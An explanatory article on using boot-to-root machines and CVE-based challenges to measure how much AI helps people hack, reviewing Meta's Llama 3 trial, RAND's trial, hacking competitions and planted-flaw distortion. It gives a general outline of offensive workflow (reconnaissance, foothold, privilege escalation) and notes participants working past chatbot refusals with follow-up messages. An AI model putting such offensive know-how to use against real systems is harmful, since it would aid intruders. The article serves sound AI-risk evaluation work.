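# Boot-to-root machines and challenges built on real CVEs as tasks for measuring AI uplift in hacking

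## What are boot-to-root machines and CVE-derived challenges?

A boot-to-root machine is a single computer, nearly always virtual, that its author has deliberately left open to attack. The player starts outside it, usually with only a network address, and must gain control of the administrator account, which Linux calls root. A CVE-derived challenge has the narrower aim of exploiting a flaw from the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list in the real software that had it. A machine can be both, because "boot-to-root" describes what the player has to do and "CVE-derived" describes where the flaw came from. Many machines are only partly CVE-derived.

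Both come from security training. Organisations pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. The testers practise on such machines because attacking a stranger's computer is a crime. Researchers now also use them to test AI. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found 81 papers in that field between 2023 and June 2026, 19 of which propose benchmarks.

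### Uplift trials

An uplift trial randomly assigns people to two groups and sets both the same task, one that would do harm outside the laboratory. One group may use an AI model, and the other works with ordinary tools such as a search engine. Uplift is the difference that access to AI makes to how often people complete the task, how far they get or how fast they finish. If 20 of 50 people take over a host without AI and 35 of 50 do so with it, the uplift in success rate is 30 percentage points. Meta has run such a trial on machines from the training platform Hack The Box.

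Measured uplift depends on the task as much as on the AI. If 48 of 50 people succeed unaided, no model can add more than 4 percentage points. If the task is so hard that nobody in either group finishes, the measured uplift is zero even if the AI helped people get most of the way, unless the organisers also score partial progress. A model may help a lot with competition puzzles, because it was trained on thousands of published solutions, but little with attacking a badly configured company server, or the other way round. An uplift of 30 points on puzzles is therefore weak evidence about uplift on servers.

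### CVE identifiers and severity scores

A vulnerability is a mistake in software or its setup that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow. When someone reports a mistake in published software, the CVE programme can assign it an identifier made of a year and a serial number. For example, CVE-2023-0386 is a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The CVE entry briefly describes the flaw. Working attack code may or may not exist elsewhere.

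Many entries also carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, where 9 and above counts as critical. The score depends on how much damage the flaw permits and how easily an attacker can use it, for instance whether it is reachable over a network and whether the attacker needs an account first. If two flaws permit equal damage, the easier one to use scores higher, so a high score doesn't indicate a hard task, and a trial organiser who picks only critical CVEs will tend to pick easier ones.

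The terms zero-day and one-day each have two meanings. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) gives the usual ones. A zero-day vulnerability is unknown to the vendor, so no patch exists, while a one-day vulnerability is public and has a fix that the system's owner has not yet applied. Benchmark designers use the terms to describe what they tell the attacker. The attacker receives a description of the known flaw in a one-day condition, but must find the flaw unaided in a zero-day condition, even if it has been in the CVE catalogue for years.

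### One host, from network scan to administrator

Brno University of Technology (2024) assigned its students a typical boot-to-root machine, in which they had to find and exploit a chain of vulnerabilities, each giving them more access, until they gained root access from outside.

The player starts with reconnaissance. They scan the address to learn which services are running, such as a website, a file share or a remote-login service, then find out what software and version each one uses and whether anything is public that should be private. Eventually they find a likely weakness, perhaps an outdated version with a known flaw or a form that handles unexpected input badly. Exploiting it gives the player a foothold, the first ability to run commands on the target. A foothold usually carries only the rights of an ordinary user or of the limited account under which the website runs. From the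 website's account, the player may need a further step to reach a human user's account.

The user flag is among that user's files. A flag is a secret string, and submitting it proves that the player got far enough to read it. The player then starts reconnaissance again from inside the machine, checking which programs run with the administrator's rights, whether anyone has left a password in a settings file, and how old the kernel is. Going from an ordinary user's rights to the administrator's is called privilege escalation, and it ends at the root flag, which only the administrator can read.

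Some machines give the attacker root access directly, with no privilege escalation step. The *User Generated Content FAQ* from OffSec, the company that runs the OSCP exam, describes two layouts for outside authors: a direct-to-root machine has one flag, and a machine that needs privilege escalation has two.

Much of the work is reconnaissance. In *Towards Automated Penetration Testing*, Isozaki, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) used public solutions to break 13 machines into 152 tasks: 72 in reconnaissance, 44 in exploitation, 22 in privilege escalation and 14 in general techniques. The seven easy machines had about 7 tasks each, while the two hard ones had 15 and 21. Two flags are a coarse measure of progress through that many tasks, because a participant who completes ten and misses the eleventh may have no flag at all. Some researchers therefore divide an attack into ordered phases and score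 each one.

A flag also shows that a participant gained access, but not how. *HTB*, by leopoldabgn, summarises a Hack The Box machine called Help, whose help-desk software has two flaws, either of which leads to a foothold. Two participants could therefore submit the same user flag after exploiting different flaws.

### Four places to get such tasks

Hack The Box is a commercial training platform whose players attack its machines over a private network connection. According to *Introduction to HTB Labs*, machines come in four grades (Easy, Medium, Hard and Insane), and each week the platform releases one and retires another. Free accounts can access the 20 active machines. Subscribers can also access the retired ones, with official write-ups and video walkthroughs. This matters for a trial because anyone can look up the solution to a retired machine, and an AI model may have seen it in training.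 Active machines have no public write-ups, which is how Hack The Box tells players to recognise them. Gordon adds in *How to Play Machines* that resetting a machine changes its flags, so an old flag won't work on a fresh copy.

Players build most of the machines. At Hack The Box, a committee judges each proposal on its realism and use of new techniques, and staff then test the build. The platform began paying authors in 2021, at rates from $200 for an Easy machine to $1,000 for an Insane one.

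Hack The Box also offers puzzle challenges, which it describes as bite-sized applications for practising specific techniques. Its ranking formula counts a machine's root flag as 1, the user flag as a half and a solved challenge as a tenth, which gives a rough idea of how the platform values the two formats.

VulnHub, by contrast, is an archive of virtual machines that anyone can download and run on their own computer. According to OffSec, which now backs it, VulnHub began as a single page of download links called Boot2Root. The blogger emvee-nl writes in *Start hacking with Vulnhub* that the archive dates from 2012 and has more than 400 machines, some of which are more like riddles than company servers. Isozaki and colleagues took all their machines from VulnHub because free downloads make an experiment easier to reproduce, whereas most retired Hack The Box machines are behind a paywall.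 Users have to contain the machines themselves, and VulnHub's operators advise in its *Frequently Asked Questions* against running them on any network that has internet access or holds sensitive data.

Vulhub is a different project from VulnHub. A group of security researchers started it in 2017, and it now offers more than 100 vulnerable environments as recipes for Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs into an isolated container. Its recipes are organized by product and CVE. The recipe for CVE-2022-22947, a flaw in the Spring software, starts a copy of the vulnerable version and little else. Each recipe comes with an explanation of the flaw and how to exploit it. Anyone using one in a trial must add the flag, decide what to tell participants, and build a privilege-escalation stage if the trial needs one.

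The two names are easy to confuse in research papers as well. Isozaki and colleagues tested AI on VulnHub's virtual machines. In *PentestAgent*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built their benchmark from Vulhub's containers and challenges from Hack The Box. A reader who mistakes them for the same benchmark would be comparing chains of up to 21 tasks with environments that mostly contain one catalogued flaw.

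Labs that prepare candidates for the OSCP (Offensive Security Certified Professional) exam copy its format. OffSec introduced the current version, OSCP+, in November 2024. According to the August 2026 version of OffSec's *OSCP+ Exam Guide* (2020), candidates have 23 hours and 45 minutes to attack six machines. Three stand alone and are worth 20 points each, 10 for initial access and 10 for privilege escalation. The other three form a small network that uses Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts across an organisation. They are worth 40 points together, and candidates start with a working username and password for the network, as if a breach had already happened. The pass mark is 70 out of 100.

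On each target, candidates must read the proof files (local.txt for the ordinary user, proof.txt for the administrator) from a live session, submit their contents, and show them in a screenshot. Missing screenshots can reduce a target's score to zero. Candidates then have another 24 hours to submit a written report detailed enough for a competent reader to repeat the attack. OffSec bans AI chatbots from the exam, so ordinary exam results can only show how people perform without them. A trial of AI uplift would have to use practice labs instead. SpecterOps' *Getting the Most Value Out of the OSCP* (2025) mentions three lab networks in the OSCP course that replicate the exam's conditions.

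OffSec now requires outside authors to make their lab submissions "AI-Resistant", except for defensive CVE labs. This means that a lab should make an automated AI solver use more processing and longer sessions without becoming harder for a human. That is useful in an exam, but in an uplift trial it could lower the measured uplift, because the lab was designed to hinder the tool being tested.

### Where the flaw comes from

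People often call all of these machines realistic because they run real operating systems, regardless of who made the mistake that lets the attacker in.

Some tasks contain real software with a real flaw. The vulnerability in Vulhub's Spring environment was a programming mistake in a product that companies used, rather than a flaw designed for a player to find. Somebody discovered it, and it was recorded in the CVE catalogue. The task's author only had to install the old version. Commercial platforms build such tasks too. In October 2026, for example, OffSec announced practice labs for two new critical CVEs.

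An author can also take real software with no relevant flaw and set it up badly. Delivery, an easy machine that Hack The Box uses as an example for would-be authors, runs the help-desk system osTicket and the chat system Mattermost. The help desk gives any visitor a working email address at the fictional company, and the chat system admits anyone with such an address. Each program works as its makers intended, but combining them creates the weakness. The author took the idea from a blog post about this type of attack, so a misconfiguration invented for one machine may still copy a mistake that organisations make. To fit both products into one box, he wrote a script that passes mail between them, which no real company would have.

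Sometimes the software itself is invented. RE, another Hack The Box machine, imitates a malware analyst's computer. Samples arrive through a file share and pass through a series of scripts that nobody ever ran outside the game, which the machine's author wrote so that players could exploit them in several places. The story is still plausible, and Hack The Box asks that the vulnerable parts be things the machine's fictional user would have a reason to run.

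These differences affect what a participant has to do, and therefore where AI might help. With a catalogued flaw, the participant spends much of the effort identifying the product and its version, finding the public account of the flaw and adapting what others have published. A search engine already does part of that, so an AI model has less to add, though it may make the adapting quicker or better. Software invented for the challenge has no advisory to look up, so the participant has to read unfamiliar code or probe the software's behaviour. A misconfiguration mostly requires patience and a sense of what is out of place. Two machines with the same difficulty grade can therefore give different uplift simply because they contain different kinds of flaw.

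One machine can contain all of these. CSIRT-MU, the security incident team of Masaryk University in Brno, published a solution to one such machine. The attacker gains a foothold through a flaw in the website's custom code, then moves to a named user's account with a password that was stored in a settings file and reused for that account. Root access comes from CVE-2023-0386, a real kernel flaw, so only the last stage is CVE-derived. Bolt, a medium-difficulty machine described by py-us3r, likewise combines a custom web application with Passbolt, a real password manager. Benchmarks can also be mixed. He et al. list AutoPenBench as 22 synthetic tasks and 11 real CVEs.

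The kernel vulnerability on CSIRT-MU's machine is real, but an email written for the game points the player towards the faulty part of the kernel. Such clues are normal. Under the Hack The Box submission rules in Fischer's *Machine Submission Process*, a machine should have a coherent path that implicitly guides players to the solution without unreasonable guessing. Company servers have no such path. If AI helps people more, or less, with flaws that an author has arranged than with flaws that arose by accident, a trial on arranged flaws will misstate the uplift, an error called artificial-vulnerability distortion. Using a real CVE does not rule out this error, because an author may still have planted clues to the flaw.

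### Puzzles, hosts and ranges

Single hosts fall between puzzle challenges and cyber ranges. A puzzle challenge is a capture-the-flag task written for a competition, usually one small program or file with one deliberately planted flaw. A cyber range is a simulated network of several hosts where an attacker can carry out a multi-step attack. Hack The Box's Pro Labs, which are enclosed imitations of corporate networks, are commercial examples. The UK's AI Security Institute tests AI agents on ranges. The Active Directory part of the OSCP exam is in effect a very small range.

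Durations overlap a good deal. In Cybench, a benchmark of 40 competition puzzles, He and colleagues report a 747-fold spread in difficulty, measured by how long the first human team took to solve each puzzle. For single hosts on its practice platform, OffSec estimates, for example, 45 minutes for an easy machine and 90 minutes for an intermediate one. A real penetration test averages 80 hours, according to the security company Rapid7, cited by Shen and colleagues. CVE-derived tasks usually belong in the middle row of the table, although some check the target's state instead of asking for a flag, as CVE-Bench does with its 40 web-application flaws.

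| Format | Number of hosts | Origin of the flaw | Usual duration | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle challenge | None or one; often a single file or small program | Invented for the task | Minutes to about a day | One flag, all or nothing |
| Single host (boot-to-root machine or CVE-derived challenge) | One | Real flaw, invented misconfiguration, invented software, or a mixture | Under an hour to several hours; longer for hard machines | One flag, or a user flag and a root flag; sometimes a check of the target's state; the OSCP exam adds screenshots and a report |
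| Cyber range | Several to dozens | The same mixture, plus weaknesses in how the hosts trust one another | Many hours to several days | Flags or milestones along the route, with credit for partial progress |

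## What happened when people attacked such machines with and without AI?

Researchers have rarely run uplift trials on vulnerable hosts. Meta ran one in 2024 on two Hack The Box machines. RAND ran a larger trial for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026, though its tasks may have involved more than one host. In both trials, novices seemed to gain more from AI than skilled participants, but neither trial gives firm evidence that AI made people more likely to complete an attack.

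### Meta's trial of Llama 3

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial as part of Meta's security assessment of its Llama 3 models. The trial tested whether the largest, Llama 3 405B, would make attackers faster or more successful. The researchers advertised in employee interest groups, and 141 people volunteered. Of these, 97 met the conditions, which included being a full-time employee and knowing how to use a Linux terminal. In the end, 62 completed the trial.

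Half of the 62 people counted as experts because they reported experience such as professional penetration testing, practical hacking competitions or a certificate like the OSCP. The other 31 counted as novices at hacking whatever their job, but they worked for a technology company and could already use a Linux terminal.

Participants worked alone, on a video call with supervisors. They first had an hour to attack one machine using a search engine but no AI model. After a five-to-ten-minute break, they had an hour to attack a different machine using a search engine and Llama. The goal each time was to run commands as root. The organisers gave them the target's network address and remote access to an attacking computer with the usual tools installed, but not the target's name, which would have made a published solution easy to find.

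Llama ran in a separate chat window and had no connection to the target, so participants copied text between the chat and their terminal. They didn't know which model they were using, and nobody told them how much to rely on it. Meta supplied an unmoderated version, so safety refusals probably had little effect on the results.

The two targets, Wifinetic and Antique, are easy Linux machines, and on both the foothold depends on an exposed password. Wan and colleagues divided each attack into four phases:

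- Network reconnaissance ended when the participant had found the relevant services on the target.
- Vulnerability identification ended when they had found the right weakness.
- Exploitation ended when they first ran a command on the target as an ordinary user.
- Privilege escalation ended when they first ran a command as root.

Participants timed themselves, and the study lead then corrected their reports by reading through what they had typed.

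Each of the 31 novices had four phases to complete in each hour, for a total of 124 per hour. They completed 32 without Llama and 39 with it. That is 22% more, but the share of possible phases rose only from 26% to 31%. No novice gained root access in either hour.

| | Novices (31 people) | Experts (31 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Phases completed with Llama, compared with the hour without it | 22% more | 6% fewer |
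| Average time saved per phase, among people who completed that phase in both hours | 9 minutes 12 seconds | 1 minute 44 seconds |
| p-value for the difference in phase completion | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| People who felt they learned faster or more efficiently with Llama | 22 | 17 |
| People who said Llama reduced their mental effort | 22 | 13 |

The p-values come from a log-rank test, which medical researchers use to compare survival in two groups of patients. Here "surviving" means not yet having finished a phase, and time is counted from the end of the previous phase. Suppose that 20 people with Llama and 30 without it are still working on a phase when somebody finishes. If Llama makes no difference, the chance that this person has Llama is 20 in 50. Adding up these chances for everyone who finishes gives the number of completions expected in the Llama hour if Llama has no effect, and the test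 compares that with the actual number. A p-value of 0.34 means that, if Llama made no difference, a gap at least as large as the novices' would arise about one time in three. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05, or one in twenty.

The novices' data mostly cover the start of an attack, because they averaged only about one phase each per hour. If each phase requires the ones before it, at most 10 of the 31 novices can have gained a foothold without Llama, and at most 13 with it. The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether Llama would help a novice with privilege escalation, since few got far enough to try.

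Llama was also a poor adviser on the later phases. In a separate test, Wan and colleagues had Llama 3 models attack a Windows server on their own. Over 85 runs, the models found open services efficiently but failed every time they tried to exploit one. Some experts in the human trial noticed the same weakness. One said Llama was good at weighing possible next steps but poor at finding specific exploits, and another called it "as bad as I am" at Hack The Box machines.

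Novices were more positive. After Wan and colleagues corrected for the number of survey questions, the only statistically significant benefit was that novices reported less mental effort. Participants' opinions had little to do with how much time they saved. The correlation between saving time and feeling that Llama helped them reach their goals was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Asking participants whether AI helped is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their performance.

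### The AI hour always came second

Wan and colleagues randomly assigned half of each group to attack Wifinetic first and Antique second, and the other half to do the reverse. Any difference in difficulty between the machines therefore affected both hours about equally. But everyone worked without Llama first and with it second, so anything that makes people do better or worse in a second hour looks like an effect of Llama.

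Practice is the most obvious example, since a novice who spends an hour learning to scan one machine will probably scan the next one faster, with or without AI. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people were still warmed up when they started the second machine after a short break. Both effects would make Llama look more helpful than it was.

Doing one task can affect a person's result on the next. *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), an earlier study of AI agents, used a penetration tester with seven years' experience as a human baseline on a series of privilege-escalation tasks. On one task the tester recognised a password from a previous one, which distorted the result. Wan and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing two machines that call for different attacks, but general skills such as scanning still carry over.

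Other problems would make Llama look less helpful. Some early sessions overran, so people with meetings may have rushed the second hour. One participant didn't like to interrupt Llama's long answers because they thought the observers wanted the full output. In an exchange that Wan and colleagues reproduce, one answer took 37 seconds. Someone who waited for 20 answers like that would lose about 12 minutes of the hour. An outage also forced seven experts to do the second hour on a later day, when they were no longer warmed up.

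The experts provide a partial check on the practice effect. They worked in the same order and completed slightly fewer phases in the second hour, so practice probably did not help everyone a lot. But experts have little to learn from an hour on an easy machine, so practice alone could have raised the novices' results and left the experts' roughly unchanged. An AI model that helps beginners most would produce the same pattern, and the trial does not distinguish between the two explanations.

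Wan and colleagues conclude in the main text that any benefits to novices were "marginal and inconsistent". They are more cautious in the appendix, where they say the novices' extra phases could be due to Llama, chance or unmeasured bias. The cautious version fits the evidence better, because a nonsignificant difference isn't necessarily a small one, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a trial of this size could detect only large effects. The log-rank test may have made smaller effects even harder to detect, because in its ordinary form it treats the two hours as though different people had worked in them, instead of comparing each participant with themselves.

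Even a precise result would have had limited scope. All the participants worked for one company, both machines were easy, and Wan and colleagues warn that uplift could differ on machines that are harder or need rarer attacks. The model is also more than two years old.

### RAND's randomised trial

Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, avoided the order problem by randomly dividing 157 people into two groups, one with AI tools and one without. People in both groups could learn as they went along, so practice alone should not favour either group.

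The trial focused on people below expert level, whom RAND classed as novices or technical participants. Some technical participants had a cybersecurity background, but they were not equivalent to Meta's experts, many of whom may have attacked systems for a living. The AI half used some of the strongest models available in 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used the models as chatbots and had eight hours for the harder tasks, according to *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026).

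The tasks covered network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND arranged them into three "attack chains", each a complete operation. Its published summaries don't specify whether a chain ran on one host or several. Sperisen and colleagues call the tasks capture-the-flag challenges, but people use that name for both puzzles and whole machines. The trial is good evidence about multi-step hacking tasks but may not be evidence about boot-to-root machines in particular.

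On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues report that their estimates for completing a chain were generally not statistically significant, so even the 18-point increase, which would matter a great deal if real, could be due to chance. In a hypothetical trial where 8 of 40 novices finished without AI and 15 of 40 finished with it, the uplift would be 17.5 points. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in twelve, which is too often to meet the usual standard for significance.

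Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, so the completion rates do not measure whether AI got people closer to finishing. A 2025 chatbot was not enough to get most of these participants through a difficult attack.

AI helped novices most on the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on. The alternative is "execution" uplift, in which AI makes every step easier.

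In a second invented example, a chain has five steps, and a novice without AI has a 50% chance of passing the first and an 80% chance of passing each of the other four. The chance of finishing is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 20%. If AI raises the chance of passing the first step to 90% and changes nothing else, the chance of finishing rises to 37%. If AI instead leaves the first step alone and raises each later step to 93%, the chance of finishing is also 37%. A single flag at the end cannot distinguish these two cases, so the organisers need a score for each step.

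If AI mainly stops beginners from giving up, a trial could overstate the uplift for criminals who are already determined to succeed. If it mainly teaches beginners how to start, the uplift could apply to anyone new to hacking. RAND's summary does not separate these two effects.

Aguirre and colleagues also compared speed. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. These figures also include only people who finished, and the finishers in each half may differ despite random assignment. If AI helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have failed, they would lower the AI half's average speed and hide part of the gain. Meta's figures for time saved have a similar problem, since they include only people who completed the same phase in both hours.

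Half of the people with AI access met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. RAND therefore measured the uplift from AI products with their safeguards on, whereas Meta measured the uplift from a model without moderation. An attacker using a model without safeguards might gain more than RAND's participants did.

RAND's result also applies to a way of using AI that is already out of date. When Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to an AI agent using models from 2026, it solved each in under an hour with little human help.

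### Competitions and case studies

Much larger differences have appeared in hacking competitions. In November 2025, Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour event in which teams with and without AI agents worked on the same 36 challenges. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026), 73% of the 120 active AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 active human teams. Across the whole field, the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams.

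The advantage shrank to 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams and was greatest on medium-difficulty challenges. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. Every AI team failed to solve the same three challenges. AI teams were slightly slower on average but three to four times faster at the very top.

These figures aren't estimates of uplift, because Hack The Box did not assign AI to teams at random. People who set up an AI agent for a competition may well be more skilled or more committed than people who don't. Another competition, Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, suggests that this happens. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, though agents held only 2.7% of the registered accounts. The AI may have lifted those teams into the top 25,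 or strong teams may have been quicker to adopt it. Hack The Box does not claim that the agents caused the high rankings.

NeuroGrid also consisted of separate challenges in nine fields, including blockchain, secure coding and reverse engineering, rather than hosts to take over. The AI advantage varied by a factor of about three across fields, so any single figure could mislead if applied to boot-to-root machines, which draw on only some of these skills.

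A smaller competition may explain why chatbots helped so little in Meta's and RAND's trials. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave 41 participants in a 24-hour campus event an AI assistant for 17 newly written challenges. They had no comparison group without AI, so they could not measure uplift. They read the 2,299 chat messages to see how people used the assistant.

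Tang and colleagues found that the participants were often the bottleneck. Novices wrote vague requests that left out technical details, and some repeated the same request in the hope of a better answer. As the competition went on, teams handed larger pieces of work to the AI, which helped the experts more than the novices. The researchers also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. The best one scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost $96.32 to run.

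The agents wrote their own instructions and ran their own tools, so they didn't depend on anyone describing the problem well. If the same is true on vulnerable hosts, a trial that gives people a chat window partly measures how well they ask questions. A chatbot may also help people more if they know what to ask for, while an agent may be just as useful to someone who knows almost nothing. Tang and colleagues' data cannot confirm this for hosts, because some of the tasks that were hard for agents required a lot of interaction with a live system, as attacking a host does.

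*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one novice using an agent for almost a year. The novice, one of the paper's two authors, was an undergraduate at the University of Klagenfurt who had worked with computer systems for about six years but had never tried hacking. After practising on beginners' puzzles, she used an agent framework called CAI on five tasks from an Austrian national competition. She and her co-author compared her results with those of 29 people who had tried that competition's tasks.

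Schachner and Wachter report that the agent made it easier to get started, mainly by providing an overview and some structure, and let her try many strategies quickly. This resembles the onboarding effect in RAND's trial, but it is one person's experience, and she knew what the study was about. The comparison group was also poorly suited to measuring uplift. Its members had volunteered through the competition's chat server and reported their own solving times, and only 31% said they had no experience using AI in their work, so some of the supposedly unaided results may have involved AI. Schachner and Wachter sensibly decline to run significance tests. Their five tasks were puzzles, such as a small web application and a program with a countdown, rather than hosts with a root account to capture.

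Some early research on penetration testing itself didn't make the comparison needed to measure uplift. In the exploratory study for *PentestGPT* (2023), a human expert carried out the model's instructions and reported the results without adding any judgement. The study therefore tested the model's own ability rather than how well an expert could do with its advice. *LLMs as Hackers* compared a professional working without AI with AI agents working without a person. A study of uplift would also need the professional to work with AI, ideally on tasks they hadn't seen before.

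### Why the trials can't isolate the effect of realism

NeuroGrid's AI teams had a large advantage on puzzles, while Meta's participants gained little or nothing from AI on whole machines. Meta's participants worked alone for an hour with a 2024 chatbot, whereas NeuroGrid's teams had 72 hours and agents from late 2025 that could use tools directly. NeuroGrid's teams had also chosen whether to use AI. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so these results don't show that puzzles exaggerate uplift.

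Comparing Meta's trial with RAND's has the same problem. RAND's participants had stronger models and, on the harder tasks, much more time, but they also faced refusals. If RAND's 18-point effect for novices is real, it could come from the stronger models rather than the tasks.

To measure how realism affects uplift, the organisers of a trial would need to randomise people to work with or without AI on both puzzles and hosts, with the same models and time limit. Suppose that AI raised success from 40% to 70% on puzzles and from 40% to 50% on hosts. The uplift would be 30 percentage points on puzzles and 10 on hosts, so a trial that used only puzzles would overstate the uplift on hosts by 20 points.

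Meta used two hosts and no puzzles, and reported the results for both hosts together. RAND used three chains of differing difficulty, but too few people finished the harder ones to usefully compare the uplift on those with the uplift on the easiest. Difficulty would be a problem even in a trial with both puzzles and hosts. If people without AI solved 40% of the puzzles but none of the hosts, a smaller uplift on the hosts might only mean that the hosts were too hard. The organisers would first have to find puzzles and hosts that people without AI solve about equally often.

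## Does real software remove the distortion of planted flaws?

Using real software removes one source of artificial-vulnerability distortion but leaves several others. This distortion is the difference between the uplift people get on a test task and the uplift they would get on a similar real host that nobody had set up as a challenge.

Let q₁ and q₀ be the success rates on the task with and without AI, and p₁ and p₀ the corresponding rates on the real target. Then

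distortion = (q₁ − q₀) − (p₁ − p₀) = (q₁ − p₁) − (q₀ − p₀).

The right-hand form is how much easier the artificial task is for people with AI, minus how much easier it is for people without it. A task can be far too easy and still give the correct uplift if it is too easy by the same amount for both groups.

Suppose 10% of people break into a real server without AI and 25% with it, an uplift of 15 percentage points. On an artificial version, the author's clues might mostly help people who have AI, raising the rates to 20% without AI and 60% with it. The measured uplift would then be 40 points, which is 25 too high. If the clues mostly help people working without AI, the rates might be 50% and 55%, and the measured uplift would be 5 points, which is 10 too low. An artificial version that is easier for everyone can therefore overstate or understate the uplift.

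To measure the distortion directly, researchers would need to run a trial on both a real organisation's server, with permission, and an artificial copy of it. Neither Meta nor RAND did this. The evidence is indirect, and most of it concerns how often automated tools succeed rather than how much AI helps a person.

### What the author of a machine arranges

The most obvious artificial element is an invented flaw. Authors tend to write a recognisable example of the flaw's type, and a model trained on thousands of such examples may spot it unusually fast, which would make the measured uplift too high. But invented software also has no public advisory, so the model can't use information about published flaws, which could make the uplift too low. Installing a real product with its original flaw removes both distortions.

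The author also guarantees a solution. Players have a reason to keep going because they know that a route to root exists, whereas someone attacking a real server doesn't know whether it has a usable flaw. If AI helps beginners partly by keeping them motivated, as RAND's results might mean, the guarantee gives the group without AI some of the same motivation and lowers the measured uplift.

A trial on a single machine that participants know is vulnerable also fails to measure any time that AI saves in ruling out secure targets. If an attacker needs four hours to rule out a secure server without AI and one hour with it, then in 40 hours the attacker can check about 10 servers without AI and about 40 with it. If one server in ten is vulnerable, the attacker can expect to find about four vulnerable servers with AI, compared with one without it.

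Nearly everything on most boot-to-root machines is a clue, because the author installs only a few services, each for a reason. A player who finds an odd file can assume that it matters. *Shell or Nothing* (Mai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticises Vulhub and Hack The Box for offering targets that expose only the vulnerable service, with no harmless ones beside it. A working server has years of irrelevant files and settings. A model would help more there than on a tidy machine if it is good at sorting through clutter, and less if it loses track.

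Finally, players know that their goal is to become root and read a flag. A real intruder has to work out which accounts and data are worth having, and a trial with these tasks doesn't measure how much AI's advice helps with that choice.

Even if every flaw on a boot-to-root machine has a CVE identifier, the attacker still has a guaranteed way in, clues and a known goal, because these come from how the author assembled the machine. A bare CVE-derived challenge can narrow the search even further, since a container with one product leaves little doubt about where to look.

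### How much of Wifinetic and Antique is real?

Wan and colleagues describe what counted as completing each phase on the two machines in Meta's trial in enough detail to sort the phases by the kind of weakness involved.

| Phase | Wifinetic | Antique |
|---|---|---|
| Network reconnaissance | Ordinary services, no flaw | Ordinary services, no flaw |
| Vulnerability identification | Planted secret: a password in a backup of a settings file | Catalogued flaw: a printer's management service discloses a password (probably CVE-2002-1048) |
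| Exploitation | Planted secret: a user account has the same password | No new flaw: the disclosed password gives access |
| Privilege escalation | Real protocol weakness in Wi-Fi Protected Setup (probably CVE-2011-5053), plus a planted secret: root's password is the same as the wireless one | Catalogued flaw in the printing software CUPS (probably CVE-2012-5519) |

Wan and colleagues give no identifiers, so the table uses those of the catalogue entries that seem to fit their descriptions. These matches are unconfirmed.

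Even the real weaknesses are partly simulated. Antique is a Linux machine that behaves like an HP network printer, so the printer is presumably an imitation that reproduces an old product's flaw. Wifinetic presumably simulates its wireless network too, since a virtual machine has no radio. CUPS may be the only real product with its original flaw that participants met on either machine.

None of Meta's novices got beyond a foothold, and on Wifinetic the foothold depends on planted secrets. Their results on that machine are therefore evidence about whether Llama helps beginners find and reuse a password that the machine's author left for them. That skill matters, because organisations do leave passwords in backups and reuse them. But it has little to do with exploiting software, so Wifinetic mostly doesn't test people on real vulnerabilities, even though it is a Hack The Box machine.

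The CUPS flaw also shows how a known goal can simplify an attack. For the last phase on Antique, Wan and colleagues' grading notes describe reading files that belong to root, which gives an attacker less power than running commands as root. Reading files is enough if the goal is to obtain a file, but an intruder who wanted lasting control of the host would have more to do.

### The same agent on invented and catalogued flaws

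*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) tested one AI model on both planted and real flaws. Its 22 teaching tasks cover the basics of a security course, such as weak passwords, database injection through a web form and badly used encryption. The other 11 tasks use CVEs from 2014 to 2024, including well-known flaws in Log4j, Jenkins and Samba. Every task ends with a flag.

When GPT-4o worked alone, it chose and ran its own commands. In the assisted version, a person gave it one small job at a time, read its report, and then set the next job or pointed out a mistake.

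| | 22 teaching tasks | 11 CVE tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 27% (6 solved) | 9% (1 solved) |
| Agent with human help | 59% (13 solved) | 73% (8 solved) |

The agent alone did worse on real flaws, but with so few tasks, a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than one time in three. Human help added seven tasks to each set, a gain of 32 percentage points on the teaching tasks and 64 on the CVE tasks, so a test using only the teaching tasks would have shown half the benefit of collaboration.

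The experiment doesn't establish that planted flaws understate what people and AI can do together. It measured how much a person adds to an AI agent, and because nobody attempted the tasks without AI, it can't show how much AI adds to a person. If the helper already knew the solutions, the gain is also weak evidence of what someone who didn't know them would add.

The two sets also differ in subject. Four of the teaching tasks are about cryptography, and the assisted agent solved only one of them. Without those four, its success rate on the teaching tasks would be 12 out of 18, or 67%, close to the 73% on CVEs. Gioacchini and colleagues also allowed the agent 60 steps on each CVE task but only 30 on each teaching task.

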